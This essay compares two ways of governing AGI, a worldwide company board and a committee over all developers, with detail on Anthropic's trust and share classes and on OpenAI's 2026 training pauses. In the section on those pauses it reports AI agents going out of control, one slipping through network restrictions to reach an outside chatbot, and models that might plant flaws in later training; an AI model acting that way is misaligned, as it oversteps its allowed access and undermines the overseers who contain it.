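# Who should govern AGI: widening one company's board to the world, or one committee over all developers

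## Two proposals for who should decide about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A few companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each has a governing body that can overrule everyone else in the company, and if the company builds AGI, that body may end up deciding what AGI does. One proposal is to fill the body with people from around the world. Another is to keep its membership narrow and have a shared committee oversee every company's AGI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested both in a single answer in 2023.

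In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who would gradually gain the power to appoint most of the company's directors. Patel asked whether the trust would control AGI if it controlled Anthropic and Anthropic had AGI. Amodei replied that this would not make Anthropic, or anyone else, the right entity to decide about AGI on humanity's behalf. If Anthropic came to play a broad role, he said, the trust should expand to include "a whole bunch of different people" from all over the world. Alternatively, the trust could stay narrow, under "some broad committee somewhere that manages all the AGIs of all the companies", though he added that he didn't know.

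Patel had asked what would happen, and Amodei answered with what should happen. As Patel inferred, whoever controls the developer will control its AGI, whether or not anyone thinks they should, unless somebody creates one of Amodei's two bodies.

Amodei had also hedged earlier in the conversation, telling Patel that systems this powerful would need the substantial involvement of a government or some assembly of governments, but that he did not want to "just hand the model over to the UN", or to whoever held office at the time. He wanted a politically legitimate process that included the people building the technology, elected authorities and everyone it affects. When Patel asked what such a body would look like, Amodei declined to design one and said people should first try arrangements out on less powerful systems. That advice works only while the strongest systems are still weak enough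 for mistakes to be tolerable. In Patel's 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said the change was coming so fast that people might have to think faster about how to govern it.

### Boards, trusts and public benefit corporations

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and has final authority over the biggest decisions. Management is running the company from day to day, which is the chief executive's job. Oversight is the power to review, approve or stop what managers do without doing their work. Ownership brings a claim on the profits but may bring very little management or oversight power. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held only 26% of the commercial company after a reorganization in October 2025, yet it appoints all the directors,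 according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property or powers for a purpose or for somebody else's benefit. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and have the right to appoint four of its seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Patel's premise that the trust would control Anthropic now looks too strong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the share prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

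Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, a US company form whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. At Anthropic, the directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects, but this duty doesn't give those people a vote in choosing the directors.

There is no agreed test for AGI. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it the equivalent of a "median human that you could hire as a co-worker", according to New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023). That is arguably a lower bar than being able to do most intellectual work. If the bar is low enough, a body whose authority begins at AGI might already have systems to oversee.

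### Altman's elected board

In 2016, Sam Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" The AI critic Gary Marcus quotes the passage at length in *Sam Altman, then and now*. Altman had also been reading James Madison's notes on the US Constitutional Convention for guidance, as Louise Liebeskind recounts in The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*. Critics have since held him to the remark about elections as a promise, though he said only that OpenAI was planning a way to hold them.

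No election followed, and the next proposal was narrower. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two of his co-founders wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the "bounds and defaults" for AI systems, but that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it. Voting on how an AI system behaves would give people much less power than electing those who control the company.

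But Altman had not dropped the larger idea. At a conference a month later, he said that governance of the technology "belongs to humanity as a whole" and that nobody should trust one company with it, and certainly not one person, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman: You should not trust Sam Altman*. He pointed out that the board could fire him. He also said that if years went by and OpenAI had not worked out how to start democratizing control, people should not trust it. Campaigners quoted this condition back at him in the *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly for AI* (2023).

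That November the board did fire him. It answered to no shareholders, and the company's charter put its primary duty "to humanity", as Fortune (2023) explained at the time. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and within four days Altman was on his way back, while most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, so the episode is a poor test of what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous system. It is a better test of the duty to humanity, because employees and investors could put pressure on the board that week while humanity at large had no way to do so. TIME's *CEO of the Year* (2023) said the board's power over Altman now looked like a mirage. Altman conceded to TIME that OpenAI had wanted democratized control of AGI and "clearly got that wrong",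 as quoted in Storyboard18's *Not controlled by Microsoft, said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

New directors are still appointed. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two: David Vélez, the Colombian founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American financial company BNY. Vélez knows Latin America well, but people there did not elect him to speak for them and cannot vote him out.

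### Why look beyond one company

Altman's rude question contains the main argument for outsiders, that people should have some say in decisions that endanger them. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and thinks the danger is high. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

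People exposed to a company's risks don't usually get a seat on its board, though. Those who live under a flight path have no vote on the boards of aircraft makers. They rely on safety regulators, and on the courts if an aircraft damages their property. The argument for a seat is stronger with AGI only if those remedies would fail. They might, because a court can do little after an irreversible loss of control, and a regulator in one country can do little for people in another.

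Directors also have reasons to put the company first. OpenAI's nonprofit and commercial boards share so many members that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", the tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes terms that bar the commercial company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety questions.

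Such rules probably deal with greed better than with rivalry. In October 2026 Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for everyone to coordinate (Huxiu, *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势*, 2026, relaying reporting by The Information). Even a director with no shares, from any country, would face the problem that if OpenAI stopped, another company would carry on.

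Control of AGI could also bring political power. Amodei told Patel that if a model could take over the world on its own, a small group whose wishes it followed could use it to do the same. That is a strong premise, but even if no model becomes that capable, AI that does most intellectual work could staff a ministry or an intelligence service for whoever controlled it. Company directors have no public mandate for either use. Making one company's board more representative improves who holds this power but leaves it concentrated in one company.

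In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman partly credit competition between companies with preventing such a concentration. That is a fair reason to want several developers, but the same competition makes each of them reluctant to stop.

### The case for leaving it to governments

Perhaps governing AGI doesn't require a new body. Elected governments already regulate aircraft, medicines and banks. They have inspectors and courts, and they can be voted out of office. A worldwide board would have to acquire all of that, and it might initially be appointed by the company it is supposed to restrain.

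Amodei's own policy programme is close to this view for now. In the 2026 interview with Patel, he asked for a US federal standard that begins with transparency rules. Targeted requirements, such as compulsory filters to block help with bioweapons, would follow once there was evidence of a serious threat. OpenAI likewise thought in 2023 that society's usual approaches were adequate for systems below a high capability threshold, and wanted no licences or audits for them.

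In an essay in The New Atlantis, Liebeskind uses a historical example to question consulting the world about AGI. She imagines Thomas Newcomen, whose steam engine drained a coal mine in 1712, calling a summit on its future with Queen Anne, Louis XIV, Peter the Great and a representative sample of serfs. None of them could have foreseen much of the industrial revolution. She argues that people deliberate slowly and badly about problems they have not yet seen. This argument also applies to parliaments, so it only partly supports the governments' side.

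Some people object to the principle and not just the practicalities. Altman told an audience that he might gather as much of humanity as possible to agree on an AI's values. According to his account in New York Magazine, one listener came up to him afterward and said this made them more nervous, because they did not want the world making those decisions.

Government oversight looks least adequate for the most capable systems and across borders. The US Congress answers to American voters, but most of the people AGI would affect are not American. Governments can also be too slow to act within their own countries. Amodei complained to Patel that US legislators had voted on a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no apparent federal plan to replace them, and he conceded that legislation is not normally nimble. He also thought the world's governments might have to work together on defences against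 misuse.

His warning about whoever holds office is an argument against a government taking possession of the model, but not against regulation, because a government that only sets rules for several companies leaves control divided. The case for a new body therefore has to rest on decisions that national law cannot cover or would cover too late.

### The two designs

A *widened company board* is the body that controls one developer, with members who represent people around the world. It might be the board of directors itself or, as in Amodei's answer, a trust that appoints the directors. Its authority comes from company law and the company's founding documents, so in principle it can replace the chief executive or refuse to release a model, and it can start work without a treaty or a new statute. It has no authority outside the company. Representation is the demanding part of the definition,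 because it takes more than foreign citizenship. Each member must have a constituency, meaning a group the member speaks for and, where there is a vote, answers to.

An *all-developer committee* is one body with authority over the AGI systems of every developer it covers, while the companies keep their own owners, boards and chief executives. Amodei spoke of a committee that "manages" the AGIs, which, taken literally, means it would run them. The version that OpenAI proposed in 2023, and that Altman reportedly still preferred in October 2026, is closer to oversight. It is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, the committee could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The companies, one government or several governments together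 could create such a committee. Developers it does not cover can ignore it, so its effectiveness depends heavily on which ones are left out.

Both proposals could be adopted together, although Amodei joined them with an "or". A committee could set limits for every developer, while a widened board decides what its own company does within them. The board's members might also help the committee inspect the company, since they would have a right to see its records and less reason to hide them. Outside inspectors often lack such help from inside a company.

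Huxiu reports that one of the options Altman put to his staff was for the leading AI companies to combine and for an international organization to manage the most advanced models. If only one developer remained, a committee over all developers and a worldwide board over that developer could be the same body. That arrangement would also have the fewest checks, because no rival company or separate committee would be left to object.

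## Which decisions one company's board cannot settle alone

Controlling AGI involves at least seven decisions, from starting a training run to dividing the profits, and a governing body that suits one of them may be useless for another. A company can choose its models' values without consulting its rivals, but slowing its own work won't reliably slow the industry.

| Decision | Who is affected | Does the result depend on rivals? | How fast? | How much secrecy? |
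|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Everyone, if the model escapes control | Heavily: a rival can train a similar model | Weeks or months | High for methods, low for the size of the run |
| Using a model inside the company | Staff, then outsiders if it gets out or speeds up AI research | Little for containing it, heavily for the pace of research | Hours to weeks | High |
| Releasing a model | Users and victims of misuse | Partly: holding back an ability that a rival already sells achieves little | Days or weeks | Moderate, mostly before launch |
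| Halting work | Whoever the work endangers, and sometimes customers | Little for an emergency stop, heavily for a long halt | Minutes for an emergency, weeks for a long halt | Low, except for unrepaired security flaws |
| Setting a model's values | Users and anyone the model acts on | Little | Months | Low |
| Allowing military use | People under attack or surveillance, and the citizens of the state using it | Heavily: the state can buy from a rival | Months for a contract, minutes in combat | High |
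| Sharing the gains | Shareholders, workers and countries with no developer of their own | Partly: a generous company has less to spend on computing power | Years | Low |

These are rough judgements. Models can do harm before the public gets them, so release may not be the most important row. Anthropic warned investors that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. If they misbehaved in this work, they could plant flaws in the training of later models, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A board that met only to approve releases would address these risks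 late.

Halting has one row in the table, but an emergency pause and a halt lasting months are separate decisions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. No worldwide board or committee could meet that quickly. A halt lasting months leaves time for a meeting, but its value depends much more on what other developers do.

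One company's refusal may do little to settle how the military uses AI. Anthropic rejected terms that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reports. Board members from around the world might have made the refusal more legitimate, but they could not have stopped the government from buying a rival's model.

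Sharing the gains is less urgent, though the sums are already large enough to be disputed. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026) covered who would gain, who would bear the risks and how the public could share in the wealth. A board can give away its own company's profits, but only governments can tax every company's profits.

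### Who is owed a say

Altman's complaint about a few people deciding what happens to him has a counterpart in political philosophy, the all-affected-interests principle. It holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defended the principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007).

Goodin started from a gap in democratic theory. A vote can't settle who belongs to the electorate, because somebody must first decide who may vote. He thinks existing electorates, such as the people of one country, make sense mainly because people who live together tend to affect one another's interests. On this view, a border is a proxy for whose interests are linked, and it is sometimes inaccurate.

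The principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who votes. Goodin avoided this circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, even an outcome the voters go on to reject. He concluded that, in principle, almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything. Since that is hardly practical, he also considered substitutes, such as making decision-makers compensate the outsiders they harm.

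A training run that could end in an irreversible loss of control could kill people everywhere, so Goodin's conclusion is less absurd for it than for a town's parking rules. The conclusion is stranger when applied to Anthropic's profits. A farmer in Malawi would be richer if Anthropic gave its profits to Malawi, so a decision not to do so affects the farmer, who therefore gets a vote. By the same reasoning, the farmer gets a vote on every oil company's dividends.

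Robert Nozick made the classic objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men want to marry the same woman, her choice affects all of them deeply, but none is owed a vote because the choice is hers by right. A developer could make the same argument about its own product. But the right to choose one's own product doesn't normally include exposing strangers to a serious risk of death, so the objection is much stronger for a company's choice of a chatbot's tone than for its choice to start a dangerous training run.

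As a repair, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggested in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. Nearly everyone has an enormous stake in a catastrophic risk, which supports something close to an equal say worldwide. Most people have almost no stake in a model's default manners, so a survey of users might be enough. Sarah Song made a more fundamental objection in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2012). She argued that the state is the proper electorate, partly because democracy needs the equality and solidarity that states help to secure. Her view would leave AGI largely to national governments, and people in countries without a developer would depend on their own governments to bargain for them.

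Compensation, Goodin's substitute for a vote, is least adequate when the potential harm is greatest. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that even the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic's directors have a duty to weigh the interests of people the company affects (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), but that doesn't solve this problem, because the directors themselves judge how much those interests count.

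Even if Goodin is right that everyone is owed a say in whether a dangerous run goes ahead, it doesn't follow that they should get it through a company's board. If three developers each endanger the whole world, a seat on one company's board gives a say over only one source of the danger.

### What happens when one of three stops

Suppose three developers each have a 5% risk of causing a disaster over some period, and a disaster at one doesn't change the chance of a disaster at another. Each developer has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, so the chance that all three avoid it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 14.3%.

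These numbers are only an illustration. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but that estimate covers AI as a whole and can't be split into a share for each company.

If one company's board votes to stop and the other two carry on as before, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The board has removed almost a third of the danger on its own. But the other two may see a chance to take its customers and cut their testing to get there sooner. If this raises their risk from 5% to about 7.4% each, an increase of nearly half, the total returns to about 14.3% (1 − 0.926²), which cancels the benefit. Nobody knows whether real companies would react that strongly.

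A committee with power over two of the three developers could stop both, but the third developer's 5% risk would remain, or more if that developer hurried. A committee covering all three might do nearly as well without stopping anyone. If it made each developer halve its risk to 2.5%, the total would be 7.3%, which is lower than the 9.75% that would remain if one company stopped altogether. I think the arithmetic supports common standards at least as strongly as it supports a power to shut developers down.

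The calculation treats the developers' risks as independent, but developers who use similar methods may share the same flaw. In the extreme case, either all of them fail or none does, so the total risk is 5% however many there are, and one company's halt does not reduce it. The calculation also treats the developers as equally dangerous, which is unlikely. A board that votes to stop probably runs one of the more careful companies, so its halt removes less than an average share of the risk.

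But a halt may also lower the total risk by setting an example. If it persuaded the two remaining developers to take more care and cut their risk to 4% each, the total would fall to 7.8%. It could also convince a government that the danger is real, since companies rarely give up business over a danger they don't believe in.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026, first after a July cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents had gone out of control. On August 18 OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic responded that week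 that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI announced the second pause, which covered training and evaluation of its latest models, on September 25, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Five days earlier, an agent assigned to find information had gone through a gap in its network restrictions and reached an outside public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and begin a new one, while ChatGPT and its other public services continued as normal. During the same pause, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays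 latest model over security concerns* (2026).

OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop without a committee, at least briefly. But OpenAI was repairing its containment, which made its own agents less dangerous whatever its rivals did. It also kept its income from existing products and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough to resume. The pause is poor evidence about whether rivals hurry when one company stops, because it was too short for them to gain much from it.

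Some evidence suggests that one company's example can spread. In September Amodei committed Anthropic "unilaterally" to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than a long halt, so this example was easier to follow.

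OpenAI seems to have found a longer pause harder to contemplate alone. Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The US government was not going to impose one. Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). American developers and policymakers both worried that slowing down alone would hand China the lead (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

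### What Anthropic will do alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause from its safety policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches. In June the company published a report in favour of keeping the option to slow down. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

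In a September essay quoted in Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026), Amodei used more urgent language, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." But his plan relied on common standards among companies in democratic countries, followed by as much cooperation as possible with authoritarian governments.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October share filing as keeping to this position. On his reading, Anthropic will bring in the outside evaluators on its own but will slow the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, which is the activity it most wants to slow. In passages quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), Anthropic supports industry-wide standards for using AI to speed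 up AI development, and accepts that these would bind it too and could slow its growth.

This is consistent with the three-developer calculation, in which stopping alone may achieve nothing. It is also convenient, since every developer can make the same offer, and if each waits for the others, nobody slows down. ABC News reports that Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He was describing a limit that rivals would also accept, so he did not contradict himself, but his argument raises the question of how much advantage Anthropic would lose by slowing down slightly on its own.

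Anthropic has kept the power to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use based on assessments before each release, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision on whether the risk assessments and resulting plans are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on Anthropic adding relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway.

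That extra approval comes at a sensible point, but the people who give it can't control the other companies. Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. This would help a board judge whether it can afford to stop, but not whether stopping would work if the other companies carried on.

### A rule for sorting the decisions

A workable rule is that a company should decide for itself, without waiting for anyone, if its action would still reduce the harm even if every rival carried on or sped up a little. If most of the benefit would disappear unless rivals did the same, the decision belongs to an all-developer committee.

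Under this rule, a company keeps control of emergency stops, the containment of its own models, and most choices about their values. The committee decides the conditions for starting the largest training runs, how fast AI may improve AI, and whether to impose long halts. For releases, the committee sets a minimum standard for all developers, and each company may be stricter. Military use needs a similar minimum, but the governments that would have to agree to it are also the customers.

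In an emergency, the company should stop the work at once. If the danger extends beyond its own systems, the committee rather than the company should decide when the work may restart, because the company has the most to lose from a delay.

The rule doesn't settle who should sit on the company's board. A widened board is most clearly useful for decisions that depend little on rivals but affect many outsiders, such as what values a model should have, because the board can change the result by itself. It could also give away more of the company's profits, but sharing the whole industry's profits would take governments.

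When managers defend a dangerous run by saying that somebody else would do it anyway, they are claiming that their board can't settle the matter alone, and they should have to take that claim to the committee. Until there is a committee, the board still has to decide. In the three-developer example, stopping is worthwhile unless it makes each of the other two nearly 50% more dangerous, and a board that expects such a reaction should have to explain why.

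## How outside members can get binding power inside a company

If a developer agrees that people around the world should have a say in its models' values, whether those people could overrule its managers would depend on the legal form of their power and on who could revoke it.

### From advisory panels to controlling foundations

An advisory panel gives outside members the least power. They can make recommendations and resign in protest, but managers can ignore their advice or dissolve the panel. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and abolished it nine days later, after employees objected to one of the members.

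A company can promise by contract to obey the outsiders' rulings, as Meta has done with its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts. If the company breaks its promise, the outsiders can sue. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the contract made an independent board responsible for the brand's social mission. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business despite that board's opposition. The board sued, failed to get an emergency injunction and eventually settled. A lawsuit over an AI model might likewise end long after the company had released it.

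Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and since 2024 Delaware law has expressly let a company sign a contract that requires a shareholder's consent before its board takes specified actions. So an outside body with a single share could hold a veto by contract, though it would have to go to court to enforce the veto. Fried, a critic of OpenAI's structure, told Fortune (2026) that such arrangements have to keep working under successors "who are not as congenial" as the people who agreed to them, and used Ben & Jerry's as her example.

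Reserved board seats let outsiders read the company's records and vote. But a minority can lose every vote, and even half the seats may not be enough to win. In Germany's largest companies, employees' representatives fill half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. If a vote is tied, the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, gets a second vote.

A special share class protects outside members' seats better. The company's charter lets whoever holds the class elect certain directors, whatever the other shareholders want, and the shares don't have to carry any claim on profits. Under Delaware law, an amendment that would weaken the rights of one class generally needs that class's approval, so the holder can usually block an attempt to take the seats away, unless the founding documents provide a way around that approval.

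A controlling foundation has even more power. It appoints the company's entire board and can remove it, so no directors from other investors can outvote its own. Control of the company then depends largely on who chooses the foundation's directors.

### Whom a director must serve

Anyone who joins a company's board takes on legal duties to the company. In Delaware, directors must make informed decisions (the duty of care) and put the company's interests above their own and those of whoever nominated them (the duty of loyalty). A director from Nigeria could therefore bring a Nigerian perspective to the board but could not simply vote as Nigerians instructed.

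In an ordinary company, these duties also favour the shareholders' financial interests, most strictly when the company is for sale. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, his takeover offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties.

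Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh other things against the share price. The law allows directors to put the public first but does little to compel them. A Delaware court will accept the balance they strike if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and don't choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, so people the company harms can't sue over it unless they own shares. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives Anthropic's closing price on November 20 as $88.91. At that price, the lower threshold is $2 million worth, or about 22,500 shares.

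Public benefit status would protect a director who voted for an expensive halt, but it would not oblige the other directors to vote the same way. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Shareholders tend to dislike the status because it shifts power from them to the board, but that shift helps outsiders who control the board.

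The duty of loyalty is a reason to put representatives in a body that appoints directors instead of on the board. They could then consult their constituencies, choose directors who share their priorities and replace those who disappoint them. But trustees have duties too. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees must serve a stated mission rather than a list of beneficiaries. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. The people a trustee claimed to represent would have no such right.

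### Anthropic's five share classes

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Its structure gives profits and votes to different groups. Lichtenberg (2026) describes most of the details in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
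| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors and settles most other matters that come before shareholders. The founders' share carries 50.1% of that vote, so public shareholders can't change the result "regardless of how they vote", as Anthropic warned in its filing. The Class T share elects the other four directors and has no part in the general vote, so it makes no sense to add the trust's powers to the founders' 50.1%.

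A large stake in the company brings few votes. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all of it in Class N shares. A founder could give away 98% of their Class A shares and still have a say in the controlling vote.

The seven founders decide by majority how to cast that vote, so any four of them control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. But the founders can name confidential, ranked successors (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*), which could delay this. If the share did disappear, the Class A shareholders would gain its control of the general vote, and the trust would still elect only its four directors.

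### The trustees and how to remove their trust

The trust has five seats, one of them vacant when Anthropic issued its prospectus. Lichtenberg names the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
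- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October 2026

All four trustees work at American institutions, and no outside constituency elected them. The trustees choose new members by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Membership can still change quickly. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined, and by late October he was no longer a trustee.

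Anthropic has always left a way to overrule the trust. In 2023 it described a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* finds that the charter at that time set a 75% threshold on one of two routes. From November 2024 the threshold for shareholders in general rose to 85%, and a separate 75% threshold applied to the founders' voting shares. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that amending the charter to modify the trust also required approval from 75% of the board. That meant four votes on a board of five and would mean six on today's board of seven, so two directors could block a change in either case.

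Critics doubted that those seemingly high barriers protected Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not showing that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. In October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no clause in the latest charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. But neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and loops presumed that the trust agreement set out how to dissolve the trust.

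On Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus that followed, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. This makes the employees' Class E shares much more important than Anthropic's phrase on the prospectus cover, "certain limited matters", might suggest. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported plans to make employees' votes a tie-breaker on some issues.

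Employees might be a good check on the founders, since many of them joined for the company's mission, but they protect outsiders less reliably. An 85% shareholder vote would have required investors with different interests to agree, whereas a joint decision requires only the founders and employees to agree, and their wealth depends on the company.

### If the trustees represented the world

The present trustees could hand over to five people who represent different parts of the world fairly quickly, because terms last a year. They would fill the vacant seat and then not renew one another's terms. The board's committee would receive notice but have no vote. According to loops, however, the trust agreement might contain further rules about choosing trustees.

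The new trustees could then elect and remove directors for the trust's four seats, although Zinner notes that one of those seats requires an additional approval. If that seat were empty, the trust's directors would lose their four-to-three majority and the board would be evenly split. Under the charter in force before the company went public, the chief executive broke ties.

Anthropic's trust has already lost its board majority through a vacancy. In April 2026 the company announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had given trust-appointed directors a majority. Jay Kreps, another trust-appointed director, resigned in May, and according to loops, his seat was still vacant in early October. If trustees from around the world took several months to agree on a candidate, the chief executive would control a divided board in the meantime.

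Suppose the trustees want to halt a training run. They can't order it themselves, because Anthropic's filing denies them authority over strategy and daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They would have to persuade all four of their directors, who must use their own judgement. If one refused, the vote would fail by three to four. The trustees could then replace that director and try again, if they obtained any approval the seat required. A united trust could probably force a halt or dismiss the chief executive this way, but it would need time and loyal directors.

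The trustees would have a more direct veto over releases that Anthropic defends mainly by citing risks its competitors already create. Under the charter that loops studied, the trust also received advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice would give the trustees time to act through their directors beforehand. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) may be referring to this combination when it tells Swiss readers that the trust can stop company decisions.

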